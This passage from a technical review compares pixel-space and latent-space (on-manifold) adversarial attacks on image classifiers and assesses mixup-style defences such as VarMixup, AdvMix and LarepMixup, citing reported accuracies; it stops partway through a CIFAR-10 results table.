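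These accuracies assume the attacker uses the same method on every image. If the attacker could choose between PGD and OM-PGD for each image, DMAT's accuracy would be at most 20.53%, the lower of its two scores, and probably less. Lin and colleagues reported a worst-case accuracy over several attacks, 36.66% for DMAT, but they included only pixel attacks.

The benefit against unseen attacks also depends on the training method. Lin and colleagues added a latent term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for clean and attacked images. This raised accuracy under OM-PGD from 8.92% to 26.82% and under fog from 18.14% to 30.64%. But accuracy fell from 46.06% to 42.57% under PGD and by one percentage point under snow.

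Xiao and colleagues found that joint training also worked on smaller images. On MNIST, its accuracy was 95.70% under PGD and 96.03% under OM-PGD, close to the best score for each attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 49.77% under PGD and 28.54% under OM-PGD. A classifier can therefore resist both attacks reasonably well, at least within these budgets, but in these experiments it had to train on both.

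### The gap between a generator and real images

On-Manifold ImageNet has an exact manifold only because Lin and colleagues replaced the original photographs with rebuilt images. With no attack, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 74.72% on the rebuilt images to 67.21% on the original test photographs, so the two sets must differ in ways that affect classification. DMAT's accuracy fell less, from 77.96% to 74.72%.

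DMAT kept its main advantages on the original photographs. Its accuracy under fog was 36.25%, compared with 23.28% for pixel training, but under PGD pixel training was more accurate, at 37.32% compared with 34.63% for DMAT. The comparison does not include latent attacks. To attack a photograph through its latent code, an attacker first has to invert the photograph to find that code, and the image the generator produces from it differs from the original even before the attack.

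Recent papers on a different problem, model inversion, distinguish the data manifold from the generator manifold. Model inversion is a privacy attack that uses a generator to reconstruct images like those in a classifier's private training data. (It is unrelated to finding the latent code of a given image.) *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the generator manifold as only "hopefully similar" to the data manifold. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) states that a generator's outputs form a manifold if its Jacobian has full column rank, which means that every small change to the latent code changes the image. A generator that produces only nonsense could meet this condition, so the condition does not guarantee realistic images.

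An imperfect generator can bias a test in either direction. If it produces unrealistic images, as on CelebA, some successful "on-manifold" attacks are off-manifold, and the classifier seems more vulnerable to realistic changes than it is. If the generator cannot produce some realistic images, the attack cannot include them, and the classifier seems safer than it is. For example, an attack that uses a generator trained only on bareheaded people could not reveal that a hat fools a face classifier.

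Better generators should narrow the gap, but they need more computation. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) describes a pixel attack that repeatedly pulls its images back towards the manifold so that they will fool other classifiers too. Versions that need little computation approximate the pull by resizing an image or reducing the number of colour levels. Latent diffusion models, a more recent kind of generator, approximate it more closely but need more computation. The resulting images can be nearer to the manifold or farther from it without being clearly on or off it.

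### Changes that alter the true class

Even with a perfect generator, an attack could change an image's true label. Stutz and colleagues tested a single VAE-GAN for all the classes. They cut the latent budget from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep labels intact, but some attacks still turned one character into another. Training on these attacks gave a slightly higher test error than ordinary training because some of the training images now had wrong labels.

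Lin and colleagues also used one generator for all ten categories and kept the original labels, so some of the failures they counted may be images whose true class had changed and which the classifier labelled correctly. Their training results suggest that this was uncommon, because latent training raised clean accuracy in their experiment, whereas label-changing attacks lowered it in the experiment by Stutz and colleagues. This evidence is indirect, since the training attacks took five steps and the test attacks took 50.

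Some researchers use the same kind of attack because it can change the image's true class. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains a VAE with 64-dimensional codes on MNIST and moves the code until the classifier's answer changes. The digit morphs smoothly as the code moves. The aim is to explain a prediction by showing what would have to be different in the image, so a real change of class is a success. We cannot distinguish such a morph from an adversarial example by the classifier's output alone.

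*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the standard definition of robustness assumes that adding a pixel perturbation $\delta$ preserves the label, and that its own method assumes the same about a generator's changes. The assumption is usually safe for a pixel budget of 8/255. A latent budget doesn't give the same assurance, because a small step in the latent code can change the image a lot.

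A classifier's hidden features do not establish how a person would label an adversarial image. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make adversarial images and steers it towards the region where two classes meet. In plots of a ResNet-50's features, the images formed clusters between the true class and the target class. But the same ResNet-50 had guided the attack, so the plots show only how a fooled classifier represents the images.

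### Recomputing the label after the attack

The cleanest test so far uses a task in which a program can compute the correct label of any image. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built Squiggles, a set of 60 by 60 images that each show a single curve. The classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they analysed most closely, a latent code of 1,200 numbers sets the shape of the curve. A program computes 100 points along the curve from this code and uses them both to draw the image and to check for a crossing.

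They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images without repeating any, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. They then attacked it in two ways:

- The latent attack changed the code with 100 PGD steps and then recomputed the true label. They tried nine budgets, the largest 256 times the smallest. At the most damaging one, accuracy was still 94.8%.
- The pixel attack had an $L_2$ budget of 0.15, which averages about 0.0025 per pixel. Accuracy fell to 12.86%.

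Trying many latent budgets partly answers the objection that pixel and latent budgets aren't comparable, since none of the latent budgets did nearly as much damage as a barely visible pixel attack. Larger latent attacks were less effective than moderate ones. They changed the true label more often, and moving far from the original curve sometimes made the image easier to classify.

The few latent attacks that succeeded mostly involved difficult images. Kindermans and Staats estimated each image's distance from the true boundary by finding the smallest latent attack that changed its real label. About 6% of all test images were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the images the classifier got wrong without an attack. The successful latent attacks fell between these two groups, and many of the altered curves look ambiguous to a person. Successful pixel attacks were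 as far from the boundary as ordinary images and often produced obvious mistakes.

The 94.8% figure is an upper bound. The attack tried to change the classifier's answer, and if the true label changed as well, the new answer counted as correct. The attack may have missed images on which only the classifier's answer changed. An attack that recomputed the true label at every step might find more errors.

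This result seems to conflict with the 0.26% accuracy of Lin and colleagues' ordinary classifier under OM-PGD. Differences in the tasks, budgets and label checks could contribute, but the amount of data is probably important. Kindermans and Staats used almost a thousand times as many training images. When they limited the training set to about 33,000 images, clean accuracy fell to 89.35%. They did not report latent attacks on that classifier, but Stutz and colleagues' experiments suggest it would have been much more vulnerable. Latent attacks may be a serious threat mainly to classifiers trained on too little data, which probably include most image classifiers.

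Kindermans and Staats also criticised the assumption that each class has its own manifold. A handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 can be identical, so the two classes' manifolds can touch or overlap. With a separate generator for each class, the latent space contains no boundary between classes, so the attacker cannot measure how close an image is to one. A generator trained only on 7s might draw something most people would read as a 1, and the test would still label it 7.

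The next experiment tested whether the pixel attacks succeed because they leave the manifold. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 was added to every pixel during training, which thickens the manifold until it includes small pixel perturbations. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This fits the explanation, but training with noise also makes a classifier's output change more gradually, which could help whether or not the manifold matters. The defence was weaker in higher dimensions. At 120 by 120 pixels, with the attack size doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy was 88.52%.

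### High-variance and low-variance directions

The manifold can also be approximated without a generator, which allows on-manifold and off-manifold attacks to be compared under the same limit on pixel changes. For each class, Xiao and colleagues computed the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most and least. They treated attacks along the directions of most variation as on-manifold and attacks along the directions of least variation as off-manifold. They gave both attacks the same $L_2$ limit and the same number of directions.

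Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack limited to the 500 directions of greatest variation left 12% accuracy, and an attack limited to the 500 directions of least variation left 22%. With all 3,072 directions available, accuracy was 5.27%. Against an adversarially trained classifier and with 1,000 directions each, the accuracies were 58.74% and 66.43%, and Xiao and colleagues again concluded that the high-variance attack was stronger. (One sentence in the paper assigns these two figures the other way round, which contradicts its own conclusion and is probably a slip.)

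These results count against the view that classifiers are weak only where they have no training data. They are compatible with Stutz and colleagues' measurements, since an unrestricted pixel attack can combine small gains from thousands of directions, most of which lead off the manifold. But 500 directions in a flat space only roughly approximate a curved manifold that may have just a few dozen dimensions, so many of the "on-manifold" images in this test were probably unrealistic.

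*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold examples as proof that leaving the data manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples. It proposes that the high dimension of a network's "perceptual manifolds" causes adversarial examples both on and off the data manifold. Other researchers still find the on/off-manifold distinction useful. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that adversarial images given to vision-language models produce embeddings that lie off the manifold of clean embeddings. However, this result concerns a network's hidden features, and a realistic image could still have unusual features.

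### Why pixel tests of mixup leave latent attacks open

None of these experiments trained a classifier with mixup, but in them adversarial training on pixels, a much stronger pixel defence than mixup, gave little protection against latent attacks. On MNIST, a classifier kept 95.51% accuracy under PGD but only 15.53% under OM-PGD, so a good score on pixel attacks does not establish robustness to latent ones.

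Adversarial training specialises in the attack it trains on, so it is an imperfect comparison for mixup, which trains on no attack. Mixup could therefore do better against latent attacks than its poor PGD scores suggest. Input mixup penalises steep slopes most heavily along the directions in which the data vary most, which are roughly the directions Xiao and colleagues treated as on-manifold. Mixup also lowers test error on many image datasets, and in Stutz and colleagues' experiments lower test error went with greater resistance to latent attacks. However, Lin and colleagues' one-step and five-step classifiers show that clean accuracy can rise while latent robustness falls.

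## Mixing in a generator's latent space

A good generator can turn a mixture of two latent codes into a realistic image instead of an overlay of two images. Two early methods train classifiers on images made from mixed codes. VarMixup averages whole codes along with their labels. AdvMix replaces only the part of a code that should not affect the label, and searches for the replacement most likely to fool the classifier.

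### How VarMixup blends two images

*VarMixup* (2020) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over latent codes, and its decoder $G$ turns a code back into an image. Making a training example takes five steps:

1. Encode two training images and take the mean code of each, $m(x_i)$ and $m(x_j)$.
2. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution, as in input mixup.
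3. Average the two codes with that weight.
4. Decode the average into an image.
5. Train the classifier on this image, with the two labels averaged in the same proportions.

In symbols, the example is

$$\tilde{x} = G\big(\lambda\, m(x_i) + (1-\lambda)\, m(x_j)\big), \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

The argument for averaging codes is that the VAE "unfolds" the curved data manifold, so that a straight line between two codes stays on it. But a blend can be realistic and still may not lie between the two originals. If a code stored an object's direction as an angle instead of as a point on a circle, the average of 0° and 90° would be 45°, which is between them. The average of 10° and 350° would be 180°, so two objects facing almost the same way would produce one facing the opposite way.

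VarMixup uses an MMD-VAE, which learns to reconstruct images while keeping the overall distribution of the training images' codes close to a chosen one. If the chosen distribution is a standard normal in $d$ dimensions and $d$ is large, nearly all codes lie in a thin shell at a distance close to $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. Two random codes are almost perpendicular, so their midpoint has a length of about $0.71\sqrt{d}$, well inside the shell. The decoder may still produce a good image from this midpoint, but the distribution of the codes doesn't guarantee it.

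A variant called adv-VarMixup trains the VAE on attacked images. The attack raises the VAE's own loss, not the classifier's.

### The claim to beat adversarial training

The second version of the paper, from December 2020, presented VarMixup as an adversarial defence and claimed that combining it with VarMI gave significant gains in robustness over state-of-the-art adversarial training. VarMI is a version of Mixup Inference that blends the test image with clean images by averaging their codes and decoding the result.

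One set of CIFAR-10 results, for models whose VAE came from a different dataset, shows what each part contributed:

| Training | Method at test time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | None | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | None | 85.58% | 47.34% |
| TRADES | None | 88.11% | 51.65% |
| Mixup | None | 95.5% | 7.5% |
| VarMixup | None | 91.09% | 10.21% |
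| Mixup | Mixup Inference | 86.84% | 25.76% |
| VarMixup | VarMI | 82.48% | 62.26% |

VarMixup training alone gained less than three percentage points over mixup and was still 37 points below adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under the same attack was 0.82%. Almost all of the robustness came from VarMI. With VarMI, VarMixup beat TRADES by 10.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 points on CIFAR-100.

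In this comparison, VarMixup has a test-time defence but the adversarially trained models do not. The same experiment included a model that combined adversarial training with mixup and then used Mixup Inference. It kept 61.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 30.85% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62.26% and 30.30% for VarMixup with VarMI. So when both had a test-time defence, VarMixup's advantage shrank to 0.69 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and it was 0.55 points behind on CIFAR-100.

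The results also depend on the attacks, most of which were oblivious, meaning that the attacker computed perturbations for the classifier and ignored VarMI. Encoding and decoding an image can remove much of its pixel noise, so a perturbation that fools the classifier alone may fail when the defence is used. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, VarMixup with VarMI had 65.11% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 77.59% under targeted PGD, compared with 46.4% and 49.49% for adversarial training. Under SPSA, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs, adversarial training did better, at 79.68% compared with 76.34%. The paper presents these results as evidence that gradient masking was absent.

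It also tried an adaptive attack that computed gradients through the encoder and decoder and averaged them over several random partners. VarMixup with VarMI did better than mixup and Mixup Inference under this attack, but the conclusion claims an advantage over adversarial training only for oblivious attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' stronger adaptive attacks had already sharply reduced the accuracy of Mixup Inference, the method on which VarMI is based. VarMI's scores under weaker attacks are therefore poor evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. All of these attacks changed pixels rather than searching the VAE's latent space.

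### The later claim about corruptions and calibration

The paper was later retitled *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space*. (A vicinal distribution describes the artificial examples that a method creates around its training data.) The latest revision, from October 2021, mainly claims that VarMixup makes classifiers more robust to input corruptions and better calibrated, and makes their loss more nearly linear around each image. Its conclusion does not mention adversarial attacks or explain the change in focus. Adversarial training is still one of the methods compared, but the comparison now measures accuracy on corrupted images.

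The corruptions are 15 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity, applied without any search for the classifier's weak points. The table gives the average accuracy of ResNet-34 classifiers over all of them, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 69.29% (94.5%) | 47.3% (64.5%) |
| Adversarial | 73.12% (85.58%) | 45.09% (60.28%) |
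| Mixup | 74.74% (95.5%) | 52.13% (76.8%) |
| Mixup on VAE reconstructions | 74.27% (89.88%) | 43.54% (62.24%) |
| Manifold Mixup | 72.54% (95.2%) | 41.42% (75.3%) |
| VarMixup | 82.57% (93.91%) | 52.57% (73.2%) |
| adv-VarMixup | 82.12% (92.19%) | 54.0% (72.13%) |
| Mixup or VarMixup at random | 83.36% (94.1%) | 54.36% (75.3%) |

The fourth row controls for the VAE's tendency to blur images, since training on blurred images might by itself help with corruptions. Pixel mixup on the VAE's reconstructions did no better than ordinary mixup and scored more than eight points below VarMixup on both datasets. So averaging in the latent space contributed something that reconstruction alone did not.

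The paper describes the advantage as a consistent 2 to 10%. That fits the CIFAR-10 results, but on CIFAR-100 plain VarMixup beat mixup by only 0.44 points and lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy. Only the method in the last row, which chooses randomly between the two at each training step, reaches a two-point gain on CIFAR-100. With a larger network, its gain over mixup on that dataset was 5.8 points.

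Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a classifier makes 100 predictions, each with 80% confidence, and gets 70 right, the gap is 0.10. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages these gaps, weighted by group size. The second version of the paper had already reported errors of 0.13 for mixup, 0.105 for VarMixup and 0.07 for adv-VarMixup on CIFAR-10. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-100, where the errors were 0.135, 0.127 and 0.122.

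### Local linearity and distance from the data

The local-linearity experiment measures how far the true loss departs from the straight-line estimate that the gradient gives:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x, y) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\Big|L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) - L\big(f(x), y\big) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L\big(f(x), y\big)\Big|.$$

Averaged over the test set, this error was about half as large for VarMixup as for mixup on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper treats the reduction as a source of robustness, but linearity is only half of what robustness requires. In the max norm, an attack can raise the loss by at most

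$$\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1 + \gamma(\epsilon, x, y).$$

Halving $\gamma$ lowers the second term but does not change the first. A steep, perfectly linear loss has $\gamma = 0$ and is still easy to attack. A low $\gamma$ makes gradient masking less likely, because the gradient then predicts the effect of a perturbation accurately. This is consistent with the low PGD accuracy of VarMixup without VarMI.

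Another measurement conflicts with the method's premise. The paper compared mixed images with the training set using Fréchet Inception distance and Kernel Inception distance, which compare the statistics of two sets of images in a pretrained network's features. By both measures, VarMixup's images were farther from the training set than pixel blends were. The paper concludes that VarMixup adds more off-manifold images than mixup does, and suggests that this is a key reason for its robustness.

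The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Both distances compare whole sets, so they can be large even when each image is realistic. For example, a set of only real cat images would differ from a training set with ten classes. Blur from the VAE could also raise the distances, and the comparison did not include unmixed reconstructions to measure that effect. Still, the result leaves the paper without evidence that its blends stay closer to the data manifold than pixel blends do, which was the reason for mixing in a latent space.

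### AdvMix and the split latent code

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, divide the latent code into two parts. Call them content $c$, which may determine the label, and style $s$, which should not. For a digit, the shape would be content and the colour would be style. They assume that

$$P(y \mid c, s) = P(y \mid c).$$

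Colour may be correlated with the label, as long as it adds no information about the label once the shape is known. For example, if every 3 in a training set is red, colour predicts the digit, but a green 3 should still be labelled as a 3.

AdvMix then minimises the loss under the worst style:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(c,y)}\Big[\max_{s' \in S} L\big(f_\theta(G(c, s')),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of styles that the generator normally produces. On-manifold adversarial training can change the whole latent code, so it relies on a small perturbation budget to keep the label correct. AdvMix relies on the split instead, so it can give an image a completely different style.

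Gowal and colleagues used StyleGAN, whose style codes act at different image resolutions. The codes for coarse resolutions affect features such as pose, and those for fine resolutions mainly affect colour. They treated the fine codes as style. For each training image, AdvMix works as follows:

1. Find the image's latent code by inversion, which needs to happen only once per image.
2. Sample a random fine style from StyleGAN and combine it with the image's coarse codes.
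3. Take up to seven gradient steps on the fine style to raise the classifier's loss, staying within 0.03 of the sampled values.
4. Repeat from five random styles and keep an image that the classifier gets wrong, if there is one.
5. Train on that image with the original label.

Several StyleGAN codes can produce the same image, but some of them no longer produce a usable image when the style changes. Gowal and colleagues therefore added an inversion loss that compares the original image with a restyled version, which favours codes that still work after mixing.

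They also tested RandMix, which uses random styles without the search. This helps show whether a gain comes from changing the style or from looking for the worst one.

### The toy comparison with mixup

Gowal and colleagues use 200 points in a plane to illustrate how their method differs from mixup. The horizontal coordinate is centred on 0 or 10, independently of the label. The vertical coordinate is centred on 0 for one class and 20 for the other. The data therefore form four clusters, two for each class.

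If mixup evenly blends a point at $(0, 0)$ from the first class with one at $(10, 20)$ from the second, the result lies at $(5, 10)$, between all the clusters, and has a half-and-half label. AdvMix instead keeps the first point's vertical coordinate and takes the second point's horizontal coordinate. The resulting point, $(10, 0)$, falls in a real cluster and keeps the first point's label, which is correct.

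AdvMix has an advantage here, as Gowal and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses knowledge of which coordinate determines the label and mixup does not. The example shows that mixup produces unlikely points, but not that these points are harmful. No real example lies close enough to $(5, 10)$ to conflict with its label, and a boundary halfway between the classes is sensible.

The example also shows why AdvMix replaces styles instead of averaging them. The average of 0 and 10 is 5, a horizontal position that neither cluster occupies. Replacing a style avoids this problem, so AdvMix can work with curved sets of styles. But it needs content and style to be disentangled, because swapping part of an entangled code would change the shape as well as the colour. VarMixup can work with entangled codes if straight lines between them stay realistic.

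### Coloured digits

In the Color-MNIST experiment, each training digit had a colour close to the average colour for its class, so a classifier could do well using colour alone. The test digits had random colours. Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGAN on the biased training set and varied how closely colour followed the label.

AdvMix and RandMix beat ordinary training, pixel adversarial training and mixup at every level of bias. Mixup did poorly, probably because it preserves the link between colour and digit. If 3s are red and 8s are green, an image blended from 70% of a 3 and 30% of an 8 also has a 70:30 mixture of the two colours, so colour alone still predicts the soft label. AdvMix breaks this link by making green 3s and labelling them 3.

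The search mattered when the generator rarely produced some colours. In a version with only red, green and blue digits and a linear classifier, test accuracy depended on how much red was in StyleGAN's training data:

| Training | Equal colours | 99% red | 99.9% red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RandMix | 88.55% | 83.18% | 53.56% |
| AdvMix | 85.07% | 85.02% | 85.00% |

When almost all digits are red, RandMix's random sampling seldom finds a green or blue one, while AdvMix searches for colours that the classifier gets wrong. When the colours were equally common, the search lacked this advantage, and RandMix was 3.5 points more accurate. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the instability of adversarial training could explain the difference. With a convolutional network and less extreme bias, the two methods differed by just over a point.

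### Faces and worst-case styles

On CelebA, Gowal and colleagues used a pretrained StyleGAN and trained classifiers to recognise smiling and three other attributes. They then attacked each test image with ten random styles and 20 gradient steps from each. Every cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under this attack, in per cent:

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
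| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 96.49 / 40.35 | 90.22 / 18.60 | 83.52 / 3.31 | 78.05 / 0.23 |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 97.22 / 50.48 | 90.95 / 30.49 | 85.16 / 3.51 | 76.80 / 0.03 |
| CutMix | 97.18 / 32.86 | 90.88 / 15.46 | 85.67 / 1.47 | 78.50 / 0.19 |
| Adversarial, pixels, 8/255 | 95.22 / 45.01 | 89.29 / 56.19 | 79.46 / 62.71 | 74.39 / 5.68 |
| RandMix | 96.70 / 39.41 | 90.36 / 23.51 | 84.49 / 3.19 | 76.41 / 0.42 |
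| AdvMix | 97.56 / 84.29 | 92.29 / 74.55 | 85.65 / 69.55 | 79.47 / 47.95 |

The results only partly settle whether pixel mixup protects against changes along the data manifold. Mixup raised accuracy under attack by 10 to 12 points on the two easier attributes and made almost no difference on the other two. CutMix lowered accuracy under attack on all four. On attribute 3, mixup slightly improved clean accuracy but hardly improved robustness.

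Under attack, RandMix did little better than ordinary training, even though it trained on the same kind of style changes the attack used. Realistic mixed images produced large gains in this experiment only when training searched for difficult ones. This is a reason for caution about VarMixup, which also mixes at random, although it changes content as well as style.

Pixel adversarial training helped more here than it did against latent attacks on rebuilt photographs. On attribute 3, it raised accuracy from 3.31% to 62.71%. Fine styles mostly alter colour and lighting, and a pixel attack can produce small changes of the same sort. Gowal and colleagues gave this explanation for why pixel adversarial training helped on the coloured digits.

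AdvMix also cut the error on unaltered smiling images by 21%, from 9.78% to 7.71%. Its clean accuracy was the highest on three attributes and within 0.02 points of the highest on the fourth. Gowal and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness need not reduce accuracy when the changes to the images are realistic. But they tested AdvMix with the same kind of attack and the same generator that they used to train it, and they did not report its accuracy under pixel attacks.

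### Which factors may change

Disentanglement lets AdvMix make large changes to images without relabelling them, but someone must already know which factors are irrelevant to the label. Gowal and colleagues say that this is often unknown and that finding a suitable representation is "rarely possible". A generator can separate coarse features from fine ones, but this doesn't establish whether either affects the label in a particular task.

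For smiling, the assumption is reasonable. In successful attacks, brighter skin and rosier cheeks tended to make the classifier predict "smiling". The suggested explanation is that the classifier had learned to associate smiles with flash photography. A person would not change the label because of the lighting.

The assumption would fail for labels such as "blond hair" or "wearing lipstick", where a change in fine style could alter the correct answer and AdvMix would train on the old one. Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of the three other attributes because of their sensitive connotations, so readers can't judge whether colour matters to them. Some of the errors behind the 0.23% accuracy on attribute 4 might therefore come from faces whose true attribute had changed. Training with AdvMix raised clean accuracy on that attribute, which suggests that wrong labels were too rare to do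 serious damage.

### Soft labels and unchanged labels

VarMixup and AdvMix label their mixed images differently:

$$\text{VarMixup:}\quad G\big(\lambda z_A + (1-\lambda)z_B\big) \;\to\; \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

$$\text{AdvMix:}\quad G(c_A, s_B) \;\to\; y_A$$

Given a red 3 and a green 8, AdvMix can generate a green 3 and label it 3. The label stays the same because only the style is mixed. With a soft label of half 3 and half 8, the classifier would learn that green is evidence for an 8, which is the shortcut AdvMix is meant to remove. Soft labels suit methods that mix content. If a method averaged the shapes of the two digits and kept the label 3, some of the images labelled 3 would look like 8s.

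VarMixup's code has no such division. When it averages two images, it mixes their colours, backgrounds, shapes and labels in the same proportion. If colour is correlated with class in the training data, VarMixup can preserve that correlation, as pixel mixup does.

Even when only content changes, a soft label is an approximation. A pixel blend of a 3 and an 8, weighted 70% to 30%, contains both digits, so a label with the same weights describes what went into it. A decoder given the same weighted average of the two digits' latent codes may draw a clear 3, for which a label of 70% "3" is too uncertain. The correct label could stay close to "3" along much of the path between the codes and then change quickly near the middle, as in the S-shaped labels that Sohn and colleagues tried.

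LarepMixup, from *Boost Off/On-Manifold Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning with Latent Representation Mixup*, mixes latent codes by averaging them or by combining them with a binary mask, and uses soft labels in both cases. The mask takes some parts of the code from one image and the rest from the other, much as AdvMix does, but the label still changes with the mixture.

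## LarepMixup against both kinds of attack

Mengdie Huang and six colleagues presented LarepMixup at a security conference in 2023, in *Boost Off/On-Manifold Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning with Latent Representation Mixup*. They wanted a classifier that resists both pixel attacks and latent attacks without training on either. They also tested five earlier mixup methods against the same attacks, and their tables are the main source on how well those methods resist latent attacks. Huang's 2025 dissertation describes the method and its experiments again.

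The LarepMixup paper calls it the first mixup method to address attacks both on and off the data manifold. VarMixup (Mangla, Singh and colleagues, 2020) had already trained classifiers on averaged latent codes, but its tests used pixel attacks. Gowal and colleagues had already attacked mixup and CutMix models through StyleGAN's fine styles. LarepMixup's tests let the attacker change the whole latent code and cover more mixup methods, but leave out VarMixup and AdvMix.

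### Mixing two or three latent codes

The method has five steps:

1. Train a generator on the classifier's training images. Huang used StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN that can learn from limited data.
2. Invert every training image, which gives it a latent code of 512 numbers.
3. Shuffle a batch of codes, pair each code with the one that lands in its place, and mix the codes and their labels.
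4. Generate an image from each mixed code.
5. Take a classifier that has already had ordinary training and fine-tune all its layers for up to 40 epochs on the mixed images and an equal number of original ones.

For the inversion, a random vector passes through StyleGAN's mapping network to give a starting code $z$. A thousand gradient steps then lower

$$\text{LPIPS}(G(z), x) + L_{\text{noise}}.$$

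LPIPS compares the generated image with the real image $x$, as in Lin and colleagues' inversions. The second term regularises the noise maps that StyleGAN uses for fine detail, so that they don't store parts of the image.

There are two ways to mix. The first, which Huang calls convex mixing, averages the codes:

$$z_{\text{mix}} = \alpha z_i + (1-\alpha) z_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \alpha y_i + (1-\alpha) y_j.$$

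The second uses a binary mask $m$ to take each coordinate from one code or the other:

$$z_{\text{mix}} = m \odot z_i + (1-m)\odot z_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of ones in the mask. Both ways extend to three codes. A three-way average draws its weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta distribution to several weights that sum to 1. A three-way mask assigns every coordinate to one of the three codes.

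Suppose the codes have only four coordinates. Let a cat have the code $(1, -0.5, 2, 0)$, a dog $(0, 1.5, 1, -2)$ and a frog $(2, 0, -1, 1)$:

| Mixture | Rule | Mixed code | Soft label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two codes, average | 0.75 cat, 0.25 dog | (0.75, 0, 1.75, −0.5) | 0.75 cat, 0.25 dog |
| Two codes, mask | Second coordinate from the dog, the rest from the cat | (1, 1.5, 2, 0) | 0.75 cat, 0.25 dog |
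| Three codes, average | 0.5 cat, 0.3 dog, 0.2 frog | (0.9, 0.2, 1.1, −0.4) | 0.5 cat, 0.3 dog, 0.2 frog |
| Three codes, mask | Second from the dog, third from the frog, the rest from the cat | (1, 1.5, −1, 0) | 0.5 cat, 0.25 dog, 0.25 frog |

The first two rows have the same label but different codes. The average is 0.79 from the cat's code, and the masked code is 2.0 from it. In general, a masked mixture satisfies

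$$\lVert z_{\text{mix}} - z_i\rVert^2 + \lVert z_{\text{mix}} - z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2,$$

so it can't be close to both originals. If the codes differ about equally in every coordinate, an even mask lands at 71% of the distance between them from each one, while an even average lands at 50%.

A masked label also gives every coordinate equal weight, whatever its effect on the image. If one coordinate largely decided whether an animal looked like a cat or a dog, swapping it would change the picture's class but shift the label by only 1/512.

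Training splits the loss in the same proportions as the label:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \alpha L(f(x_{\text{mix}}), y_i) + (1-\alpha)L(f(x_{\text{mix}}), y_j).$$

In the main experiments, Huang drew $\alpha$ from the uniform distribution $\text{Beta}(1,1)$. For masks, Huang drew a probability $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then set each mask coordinate to 1 with probability $p$. This makes $\lambda$ almost uniform too, so the two-code modes differ in the images they produce but hardly at all in how soft their labels are.

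### Why the mixtures might help

According to Huang, mixing two images of the same class should produce a new, realistic member of that class, which helps against latent attacks. If the images come from different classes, the mix should fall between those classes, near the decision boundary. Training on this mix with a soft label lowers the classifier's confidence there, which is supposed to help against pixel attacks.

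When examples are picked at random from ten equally common classes, only about one in ten pairs and one in a hundred groups of three all come from the same class.

The argument about pixel attacks also depends on what "off-manifold" means. Huang gives each class its own manifold, so a blend of a 3 and an 8 is off-manifold in the sense that it belongs to neither class. But the blend still lies on the generator's manifold, because the generator produced it. PGD produces faint pixel noise, which a StyleGAN trained on clean photographs is unlikely to generate. With the noise maps fixed, its 512-number codes can vary a small colour image in at most 512 of 3,072 independent directions. The mixtures may therefore smooth the boundary between classes without covering the region that pixel attacks use.

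### Scores on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Huang tested three sizes of PreActResNet, a common residual network, and averaged six runs of each mixup method. The attacks included DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (CW). DeepFool repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as a flat surface and moves the image just across it. CW searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, with no fixed limit on its size.

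The classifiers take pixel values from −1 to 1, so Huang's pixel budgets are half as large on the usual 0-to-1 scale. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.05 is about 6.4/255, and the SVHN budget of 0.1 is about 12.8/255. The latent budgets have the same numerical values. PGD took 100 steps and OM-PGD took 40.

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 for the smallest network, PreActResNet-18, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | DeepFool | CW | OM-FGSM | OM-PGD |
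| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.37 | 32.07 | 28.93 | 7.59 | 10.36 | 2.60 | 51.02 | 21.68 |
| Input mixup | 84.48 | 63.58 | 68.12 | 56.63 | 37.97 | 41.11 | 58.53 | 44.11 |
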